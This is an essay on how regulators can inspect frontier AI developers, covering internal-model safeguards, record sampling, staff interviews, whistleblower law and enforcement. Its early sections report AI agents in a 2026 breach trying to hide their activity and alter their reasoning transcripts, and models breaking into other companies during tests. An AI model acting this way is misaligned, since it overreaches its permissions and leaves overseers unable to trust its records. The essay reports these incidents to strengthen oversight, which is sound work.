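Outsiders can try out a released model, but they usually know nothing about an unreleased one that is already writing code or running experiments inside the company. The unreleased model may also have weaker safeguards. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI, who told reporters in September that models inside the labs "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". He thought this might have contributed to some of the year's incidents, but did not name one.

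Chan gave no figures, so we can't tell from these remarks how common the problem is. The developers' admissions are stronger evidence for particular cases. Gioino reports that OpenAI described its safeguards as "intentionally not enabled" during the test that led to the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic acknowledged that its models ran without the public versions' monitoring and filters when they broke into three companies.

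Testers often have to stop a model from refusing, but they should still monitor it and keep it disconnected from the internet. Both precautions matter more when the model doesn't refuse. The checklist should therefore list each safeguard separately.

For each internal model, an inspector should establish:

- when its first job ran, and which safety tests it had passed by then
- which safeguards were on, for which users and on which machines
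- what it could reach, including the internet, the company's code and the monitoring system itself
- who could stop it at three in the morning, and whether they have ever done so

Inspectors have to take the list of models from the computing records, since a company may not count a half-trained experimental version as a model "in use".

A monitor that is switched on may still miss things. Replaying the records of a past incident is one way to test it. OpenAI did this and announced in October that its new monitors had flagged the Hugging Face breach more than 30 hours ahead, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. That is encouraging, but the engineers who built the monitors knew about the breach, so the result is weaker evidence that the monitors would catch an unfamiliar one. A replay also can't show whether the person on call would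 have acted. In June, OpenAI's staff received a warning and let the evaluation continue. A better test is to have a few trusted people stage a harmless violation, without telling the monitoring team or the engineer on call, and time the response.

Inspectors also can't assume that an AI agent's records are accurate. Chan's colleague Sam Manning said at the same briefing that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had tried to hide their activity and modify the transcripts of their reasoning. Network logs and records from the chips are more reliable, as long as the agent had no way to change them. Chan also described the AI tools that investigators used to review the agents' records as "super, super unreliable". An inspector who uses such a tool to search a million log entries should have people read a random sample of the entries that the tool marked as harmless.

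### How many records to read

A large developer may have thousands of tickets and access records, and an inspector can read only some of them. If a share p of the records is faulty and the inspector picks n at random from a large set, the chance that all n are clean is (1 − p)^n. To have at least a 95% chance of finding one fault, the inspector needs

n ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − p)

| Share of records that are faulty | Records to read |
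|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Dividing 3 by the share of faulty records gives nearly the same answer.

Checking a sample of records can miss rare faults. If an inspector reads 59 records and finds nothing wrong, a fault rate of 5% or more is unlikely. But if 1% of the records were faulty, a sample of 59 would still contain no faulty records 55% of the time. A 1% fault rate may be tolerable for tickets about minor alerts, but even one unapproved copy of a model's weights is too many, so the inspector needs an automated check of every record to look for those copies.

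The table's figures also depend on the inspector recognising every fault. If a careful inspector notices only half of them, finding one when 5% of records are faulty takes 119 records instead of 59. Someone can measure the share an inspector notices by slipping a few records with known faults into the pile.

Small sets work differently. Suppose a company made 40 release decisions, two of them faulty. After the inspector has read 31, nine are left, and the chance that both faulty decisions are among those nine is

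9/40 × 8/39 = 4.6%

If two of 40 release decisions are faulty, an inspector who reads 30 at random has a 5.8% chance of missing both, so 31 is the smallest sample that gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only one is faulty, the inspector has to read 38 for the same chance. It makes more sense to read all 40, especially since release decisions matter more than almost any other record.

Inspectors can read far fewer tickets if they sample from the periods when faults are most likely. Suppose 20 of a year's 2,000 tickets are faulty, and all 20 are among the 200 written in the fortnight before a launch. A random sample from the whole year needs about 280 tickets for a 95% chance of finding a fault, while a sample from that fortnight needs 27. But a company that knows inspectors always check the fortnight before a launch can skip steps at other times. The inspector should therefore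 take most of the sample from the risky periods and some from the rest of the year.

The inspector has to draw the random sample, and only after the company has handed over the complete list. If a fault turns up, the inspector should then read everything from the same team and the same weeks to find out whether it was a one-off mistake or a regular practice.

### Interviewing staff

Records often can't show why something happened, or that a proposed test never took place. Akash Wasil and co-authors have proposed that governments regularly interview employees of frontier AI companies, using a fixed set of questions and following up where needed. Asking everyone the same core questions lets the interviewer compare answers. It also keeps an employee who gives an awkward answer from standing out as the one who raised the subject.

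No manager or company lawyer should be in the room during the interviews, though employees may want a lawyer of their own. The inspector should choose whom to interview, using the staff list and the records, and shouldn't spend much time on executives. At Daihatsu, hardly anyone above the level of group leader took part in the cheating. Good people to interview include those who ran the tests, engineers who were on call during an incident, anyone who objected in writing, contractors, and staff who left in the past year.

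Suppose 10% of a company's staff know about a hidden problem, and each of them would mention it in an interview with a 50% chance. Each randomly chosen interview then has a 5% chance of revealing it, so 20 interviews have a 64% chance and the inspector needs 59 for 95%, as with the records. Now suppose that four of the 12 people on the evaluation team know. Interviewing the whole team gives a 94% chance with only 12 interviews. It also protects whoever talks, since the company can't tell which of the 12 it was. (Colleagues may all have agreed to keep quiet, in which case the chance is much lower.)

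An inspector will learn more by asking interviewees specific questions than by asking "Is safety taken seriously here?", which invites generalities. For example, the inspector could ask which test they wanted to run and couldn't, what they would have done with two more weeks, or what happened the last time someone tried to stop a job.

An inspector should treat an employee's account as a lead and check it against records. Suppose an engineer recalls that a manager stopped a biology test in the second week of March because the scores were getting too high. If the engineer is right, the job system should show a job cancelled that week with high partial scores, and there may be a message giving the reason. If the job exists but its scores were ordinary, the engineer may have misunderstood why the manager stopped it. The inspector should also ask whether the engineer saw the scores or only heard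 about them. To avoid identifying the engineer as the source, the inspector should request several weeks of records from several teams.

In a 2024 survey of 1,921 fraud cases by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, 43% came to light through tips, about half of them from employees, and only 3% through an external audit. But most of these cases involved people stealing from their employer, which companies want to know about. Skipping safety tests benefits the employer, at least in the short run, so a company may be less willing to hear about it.

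The study of large US companies by Dyck, Morse and Zingales is a closer match. Employees exposed 17% of the frauds in that study. They exposed 41% in health care, where a whistleblower can claim part of the money that the government recovers, and 14% in other industries. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said that they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost responsibilities after coming forward.

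Rewards would therefore probably help at AI companies too, though not if they were a share of California's fines. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects. Thirty percent of a $1 million fine is $300,000, less than many frontier researchers earn in a year. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo risked almost $2 million of OpenAI equity by refusing to sign an agreement never to criticise the company (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Inspectors should ask to read a company's confidentiality and severance agreements, because employees who have signed one may be afraid to talk to them.

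### Whistleblower protection

California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The state's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to the government or a supervisor. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected workers who report breaches of the AI Act. Congress is considering a federal whistleblower law.

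| Law | Who has protection | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | State attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with power to act |
| California's general law | All employees | A suspected violation of any law | Government, or a supervisor or colleague with power to act |
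| EU directive | Employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff | Breaches of the AI Act | The company or the authorities; the public in limited cases |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) | AI workers | Violations of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security | Government, Congress or the company |

SB 53 protects reports of violations of the law itself as well as warnings about catastrophic risks, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Sayidali and colleagues overlook the first protection when they criticise the law for covering only catastrophic risks. Since SB 53 obliges large developers to follow their own frameworks, a safety engineer who reports a breach of the framework is protected even if nobody was in danger. A salesperson who discovers the same breach could probably rely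 on general whistleblower law.

Late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who qualifies for whistleblower protection, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The law covers only employees with safety duties, which excludes contractors who run tests for the company. Contractors ran some of the tests that went wrong in 2026, including the one in which Anthropic's models broke into other companies.

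Under SB 53, once an employee shows in court that making a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also send monthly updates to anyone who reports through the anonymous channel, and pass the reports to directors at least once a quarter. An inspector can also compare the channel's records with the quarterly summaries for directors, since every report in the channel should appear in them.

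The European directive covers more people and puts the burden of proof on the employer. But most frontier developers have their research staff in the United States, and an engineer in San Francisco probably can't use a right that European countries grant through their own employment laws. And because the directive covers breaches of EU law, a worker who fears a danger that the AI Act doesn't forbid has a weaker claim.

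A pending federal bill would address this problem. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the yearly defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues explain that existing federal protections for private employees apply to particular kinds of wrongdoing and mostly don't cover warnings about AI safety. To be protected under Grassley's text, a worker would need only a reasonable belief that the danger was real. The bill would also stop companies from using employment contracts to force these disputes into private arbitration. The amendment would extend the protections to contractors. A draft of a broader law, the Great American AI Act, also has a whistleblower section. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger protection, like most of this but consider it incomplete.

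These laws mainly protect reports made to governments or within the company. An employee who tells an outside evaluator such as METR about a problem generally has no clear protection, even if the company invited the evaluator in, because these evaluators are private organisations. The same will be true for employees who report problems to auditors under the White House Accord.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

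On 1 October 2026, two days after signing the Accord, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three members of its safety staff. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently.

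An OpenAI spokesperson said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) summarises a more detailed Wall Street Journal report. In September, a news article described a design in OpenAI's Astra model that made its reasoning harder for people to follow. OpenAI apparently treated the article as a leak and began an investigation. It suspected the three of passing details of model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. Its security team asked them to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and found that some of them had used disappearing messages.

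The three deny that they shared confidential information with outsiders or were the source of the article. They say OpenAI gave each of them a different reason. Korbak says he was told, but not in writing, that the reason was how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni says the company told him he was talking too much to outside safety organisations. He had been working on commitments between companies to keep AI reasoning readable, and according to the three researchers' joint letter, he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Wang says the reason she was given was her access to an executive's email. Forlini reports that she wrote on X that the company had given her this access for recruiting and had not completed her request to remove it. She also says she opened one email by accident and reported it within minutes, according to Koch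 and his co-authors.

OpenAI replied on 9 October that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. It has not published the evidence. At the end of October, 20 House Democrats asked the company what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and whether it had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They wanted answers by 13 November, according to Constantin, but OpenAI does not appear to have replied publicly.

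Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. A company has to protect its model designs, and OpenAI had particular reason to worry because police had arrested one of its engineers weeks earlier for allegedly bugging a meeting room. Sending disappearing messages to an outsider looks bad, but OpenAI has named no document that the three shared, and an executive's email has no obvious connection with Greenblatt or METR. The messages that might have proved the leak or cleared the researchers have been deleted.

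The effect on other staff doesn't depend much on who is right. An OpenAI employee who deals with an evaluator knows that METR's main technical contact was dismissed, and that he says it was because of how he did his job. An employee who doesn't know which conversation OpenAI objected to is safest saying as little as possible. The three researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify giving outside auditors less access. Koch and his co-authors point out that less than three weeks before the dismissals, Sam Altman had called "employee-like access" for independent evaluators "a great idea". Such access is much less useful if employees are afraid to explain what the evaluator is looking at.

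Existing law would probably have given the three little help with these conversations, because neither METR nor Greenblatt is a government authority. Until that changes, the protection has to come from the contract between the developer and the evaluator. Some terms would have made the OpenAI dispute easier to resolve:

- The developer names the staff who may speak to the evaluator, and states in writing which subjects and documents they may discuss.
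- These conversations take place on a channel from which both sides keep a copy. Nobody uses disappearing messages.
- Any employee can also approach the evaluator in confidence, through a channel that the developer can't read.
- If the developer dismisses, suspends or moves one of the named staff, it tells the evaluator within a week and gives its reasons in writing.
- The evaluator may interview former staff, and the developer won't enforce confidentiality agreements against them for what they say there.

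The evaluator is already bound to secrecy, so a trade secret sent to it through the confidential channel has not reached a competitor or a newspaper. This answers an objection a developer might raise, that the channel would let a real leaker use the evaluator as cover.

To protect themselves, employees whose job includes talking to evaluators should get that duty in writing, use only the approved channel, and ask for written confirmation when a manager gives permission verbally. If the developer dismisses one of these employees during a review, the evaluator should interview that person before finishing the review and state in the published report whether the developer allowed the interview.

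## Acting on what an inspection finds

Suppose an inspector compares a developer's computing logs with its approvals and finds agent jobs that seem to have run before they were approved. The developer may have violated its framework, or one of the records may be wrong. Before acting, the inspector needs a rough idea of how likely each explanation is.

### How much a flag proves

Assume that 10% of firms violate a rule, and that a check flags 70% of the violators and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Among 1,000 firms:

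| | Violators | Compliant firms | Chance that a firm in this row is a violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Flagged once | 70 | 90 | 44% |
| Flagged by two independent checks | 49 | 9 | 84% |

When violations are rare, a single flag from this fairly good check is more likely to be wrong than right, because there are so many compliant firms to flag by mistake. A flagged firm is guilty one time in eight if 2% of firms violate the rule, but three times in four if 30% do.

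The 84% figure is correct only if the two checks make errors independently, which they don't if they use the same company-supplied data. For example, if an error in a server's clock makes approvals look late, they will look late in every check that uses its timestamps. Suppose half of the wrong flags come from faulty data that both checks share. Then about 47 compliant firms get two flags instead of nine, and the chance that a firm with two flags is guilty is only 51%. Clean results are also less reassuring when the checks share data, because a company that has doctored its logs will pass both. The second check should therefore use data from another source, such as network records or an interview.

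How sure the inspector needs to be depends on the response. Asking for an explanation takes little effort, so one flag is enough. A fine can wait for better evidence, but a stop on deployment may not be able to, because the danger continues in the meantime. Suppose that the suspected violation, if real, adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster for each week the model stays in use, and that a week's pause costs the developer $38 million in sales. The expected harm from a real violation is $100 million a week, so a pause is worthwhile once the chance that the violation is real exceeds 38%. One flag would justify a short pause here, but not a fine.

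### Matching the response to the fault

*Federal Aviation Administration Compliance Program* (2022) sets out how the US aviation regulator chooses between corrective help and legal enforcement. For simple mistakes, flawed procedures and lack of understanding, the FAA prefers training or a better procedure, and then verifies that the remedy worked. It uses legal enforcement for reckless or intentional violations, for firms that refuse to fix a problem, and for anything else that poses an unacceptable risk.

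Inspectors should base the punishment on how much the lab is to blame, and the speed of their response on how dangerous the problem is. Even an honest mistake is a reason to stop a dangerous model the same day if it leaves the model unmonitored.

| Response | Honest error | Negligence | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction, with proof that it worked | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Repeat inspection | Of the corrected item | Of the responsible team's other work | Of the whole company, with records it can't edit |
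| Publication | If the error misled the public | Yes | Yes |
| Fine | No | If the harm was serious or the company ignored a warning | Yes, well above what the company gained |
| Stop on deployment | If the danger is serious | If the danger is serious | Also if nobody can now trust the safety evidence |

In the earlier example, 110 agent jobs ran before approval. This was an error if an engineer misread the approval date, negligence if nobody was responsible for checking approvals, and deception if a manager told staff to leave the jobs out of the register. If it was deception, the inspector has to doubt the rest of the register too.

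The direction of a company's mistakes can help separate these cases. If honest errors are equally likely to raise or lower a safety score, ten errors will all raise it only about once in 1,000 times. But that pattern can come from negligence rather than deception, since staff who double-check only the bad results will produce it without meaning to.

The enforcement policy of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, NRC (2013), takes into account a violation's actual and potential consequences, how long it lasted, and whether it made the agency's oversight harder. AI inspectors should likewise consider whether a violation made their oversight harder. Deleting the log of a harmless test does no direct damage, but the next log deleted may be from a dangerous test.

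*Article 93* gives the European Commission powers that cover much of this scale. The Commission can start with a structured dialogue and make a provider's promises binding. It can request measures to comply with the Act or, if its evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, to reduce a systemic risk. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It may fine a provider only for an intentional or negligent breach, and only after sharing its preliminary findings and hearing the provider's answer. An honest error can therefore lead to a recall but not a fine, although the Commission can fine a provider that ignores a requested measure.

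The AI Office has started with one of its milder powers. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In the United States, the power to block a model exists only in proposals such as the Senate draft, which would let the company challenge a block in federal court, according to Stan.

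Shimshack and Ward (2005) studied water pollution by US paper mills and found no detectable effect of non-monetary sanctions, so inspectors who issue only warnings to avoid conflict may not deter violations. One additional fine, however, reduced violations across the state by about two thirds in the following year, largely because other mills concluded that the regulator was serious. AI developers would surely notice a rival's fine too, but a $1 million fine might convince them that violations are cheap.

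An order to stop should be as narrow as the danger allows. If the problem is unmonitored agent work, the inspector can stop that work and leave the public product running. The order should also state what evidence is needed to lift it and who will judge that evidence. When OpenAI paused work on Astra, it decided for itself what evidence it needed to resume and who would judge it.

### Inspecting past violators more often

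Many firms comply with regulations even though inspections are rare and fines are small. The economist Winston Harrington offered an explanation in 1988. When a regulator catches a firm breaking the rules, it can put the firm on a watch list, with more frequent inspections and heavier fines until the firm passes an inspection. Firms on the list then comply partly to get off it.

Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested the idea with 114 students playing firms. In one version, complying cost 200 experimental dollars a round.

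| | Ordinary firms | Firms on the watch list |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of inspection | 20% | 50% |
| Fine for a violation | 50 | 300 |
| Average cost of violating | 10 | 150 |
| After an inspection | A violator goes on the list | A compliant firm has a 90% chance of leaving it |

For a firm on the list, violating costs 150 per round on average and complying costs 200, so a firm that considered only the current round would violate. But a firm that always violates never gets off the list. If each future round counts for 90% as much as the one before, violating every round costs it 1,500 in total, while complying when on the list and violating when off it costs about 877. The chance to get off the list can therefore make a firm comply even when a modest fine alone would not.

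The drawback is that firms with good records violate freely. In this example, a firm would spend 69% of its time off the list and comply only during the other 31%. Spreading the same number of inspections evenly would still be worse, because every firm would face a 29% chance of a 300 fine, or 88 on average, and none would comply.

The students behaved roughly as predicted, though the differences were less sharp. Students on the watch list broke the rules 37% of the time, and those off it 89%. When a clean inspection gave only a 10% chance of leaving the list, violations by students on it rose to 49%. A watch list apparently works better when firms have a realistic chance of getting off it.

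Evidence from real factories also supports being stricter with repeat offenders. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) estimated that treating them like everyone else would increase US pollution damage by 164% if total fines stayed the same. That figure comes from a model of how plants would respond, since nobody has ended the policy.

Harrington assumed that all firms are alike and that the regulator knows what compliance costs them. *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (Raymond, 1999) showed that Harrington's result may not hold without those assumptions. *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations* (Friesen, 2001) shows a more important limit for AI. If the regulator wants every firm to comply all the time, a watch list gives no advantage. A firm off the list complies only if the average fine there exceeds its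 cost of complying, so the regulator needs as many inspections as it would without a list.

Full compliance is the sensible goal for dangerous models, so inspectors should examine every frontier release and use the developer's record to decide how thoroughly to do so. They will have to save effort somewhere, since the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

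At the 10% rate assumed above, a developer that always complies has an 88% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once in 20 inspections. If developers could never leave the watch list, nearly all of them would end up on it. The inspector should therefore add a developer only after confirming a violation. The inspector should also keep some deep inspections for companies with clean records, given what the European bank tests suggested about banks with good models.

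### Lighter treatment for companies that report themselves

A violator with a 10% chance of paying a $100 million fine expects to lose $10 million. If the regulator charges $9 million to a company that reports itself, the company is better off confessing, and violating costs almost as much as before. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, point out that the regulator also saves the cost of detecting violations that firms report, and that firms face a known penalty instead of a gamble. With AI, self-reporting also lets someone fix the problem sooner.

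A company can only report what it has found, and it may prefer not to look. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, point out that firms fear regulators will use the firms' own investigations against them. They propose making the fine depend on how hard the firm investigated. An AI developer that searched its logs and found a breach would then face a smaller fine than one that had the same breach but never searched.

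The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces fines for firms that report their own violations. According to *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004), the agency waives the punitive part of a fine if the firm finds the violation through systematic audits, discloses it within 21 days and corrects it within 60. It cuts that part by 75% if the firm found the violation some other way. Repeated violations and those that may cause serious harm don't qualify. The agency can still take back whatever the firm gained, and that rule is worth copying. Under such a rule, a developer that skipped a one-week test and later confessed would avoid the punishment but still lose the $38 million it gained.

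Companies have mostly used the policy to report minor violations. Pfaff and Sanchirico found that 91.5% of the violations reported under it concerned paperwork, compared with 17% of those found by ordinary enforcement. In one batch of 600 violations, 511 were a telephone company's failures to notify authorities about batteries. *Corporate self policing and the environment* compared 551 companies that reported themselves with 551 that did not, and also found that self-reports favoured paperwork violations over more serious ones.

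This doesn't prove that the companies were hiding worse violations, because the policy excludes serious harm and so gave them less reason to report it. But an AI developer could send 40 reports about late forms, earn a reputation for candour and keep quiet about an unapproved training run. The inspector should check whether the violations a company reports are less serious than those that inspections find there. Each report should also include a signed statement that the company knows of no related or more serious violation. *Penalizing Lies and Optimal Monitoring* (2019) supports an extra penalty for lies in self-reports, and finds that it helps even when the scheme can't make everyone truthful.

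### Do inspections reduce harm?

The best evidence comes from California, where the workplace safety agency chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random to inspect between 1996 and 2006. Comparisons without random selection are misleading because inspectors often visit after an accident. Those workplaces have more injuries to begin with, and their injury rates often fall after a bad year whether or not anyone visits.

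In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, Levine (2012) told Congress about a study of these visits that he did with Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson. They paired each of 409 inspected firms with one that the agency could have chosen but didn't, in the same industry and region and with a similar number of employees. They counted injuries from insurance claims because inspectors often make firms keep better injury logs, which can make a safer workplace look more dangerous.

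Inspected firms had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs. The reduction seemed to last at least five years, the longest period studied. Inspected firms had no detectable loss of jobs or sales, but the sales estimate was too imprecise to rule out a fall of about 8%. Levine put the benefit of one inspection at very roughly $230,000 over five years, assuming all the costs of injuries fell by 26%. If they fell by 9.4%, in line with the number of injuries, the benefit would be about $86,000.

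The study is good evidence that an inspection can change what a firm does, and that the change can last after the visit. It is much weaker evidence about rare disasters. Suppose one firm in 1,000 has a disaster each year and inspections halve that risk. Over five years, the researchers would expect two disasters among the 409 uninspected firms and one among the inspected firms, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A reliable comparison would need more than 9,000 firms in each group, and only a few companies build frontier AI.

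Measures that prevent common injuries may do little to prevent disasters. After an explosion killed 15 workers at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, a panel led by former secretary of state James Baker found that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence that its refineries were safe from such accidents. An AI regulator should measure faults that could plausibly lead to a disaster, such as unmonitored agent jobs or slow responses to alerts. To test whether inspections make those faults less common, it could choose at random which teams to inspect first and compare them with teams not yet inspected.

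### Testing the inspectors

An inspection that finds nothing is informative only if the inspectors would have found a problem if there had been one. The most direct way to test this is to plant faults. In 2015 undercover testers got banned items past US airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, ABC News reported. At an AI developer, someone outside the inspection team could add 20 false entries to a copy of the records. If the inspectors find 14, their detection rate is about 70%, though with so few entries it could be anywhere from 46% to 88%. The tester should also include records known to be clean, to measure how often the inspectors raise false alarms. Planted faults only measure how well inspectors find tricks the tester thought of, so former employees of AI companies would be useful testers.

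A second team can repeat an inspection without seeing the first team's results, much as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. Suppose the first team finds 12 faults and the second finds 10, with six in common. The first team found six of the second team's 10, which suggests that it detects about 60% of faults. If so, there are about 12/0.6 = 20 faults in total, including about four that neither team found. The real total is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the obvious faults.

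The agency should also compare its old reports with later incidents. If developers with clean reports and those with bad reports have serious incidents equally often over the next year, the reports may be worthless, or the developers with bad reports may have fixed their problems. Because there are so few incidents, it is more useful to ask of each one whether its cause was already there when inspectors visited, whether they looked at it, and what they wrote. Someone outside the agency should do this, since inspectors have a reason to claim that the developer hid whatever they missed.

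### When inspection goes wrong

Inspectors can be too harsh. If they punish every small fault, staff will stop writing down their doubts and companies will stop reporting their own faults. One warning sign is that self-reports fall while inspectors keep finding as many faults as before. Another is that a second team or a court often overturns their findings.

Box-ticking is harder to notice because the agency looks busy. Its inspectors may issue hundreds of findings about missing signatures but none about weak tests, and close each case when the company sends a document. Planted faults can reveal box-ticking, for example if inspectors catch a missing date but overlook a safety test that gave the model no tools.

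Pressure on inspectors, from the company or their own superiors, tends to appear between the first draft and the final report. The agency should keep every draft and record who changed each finding and why. If findings usually become milder, especially just before a launch, or if many end up just below the level that triggers a fine, someone should interview the inspectors who wrote the originals.
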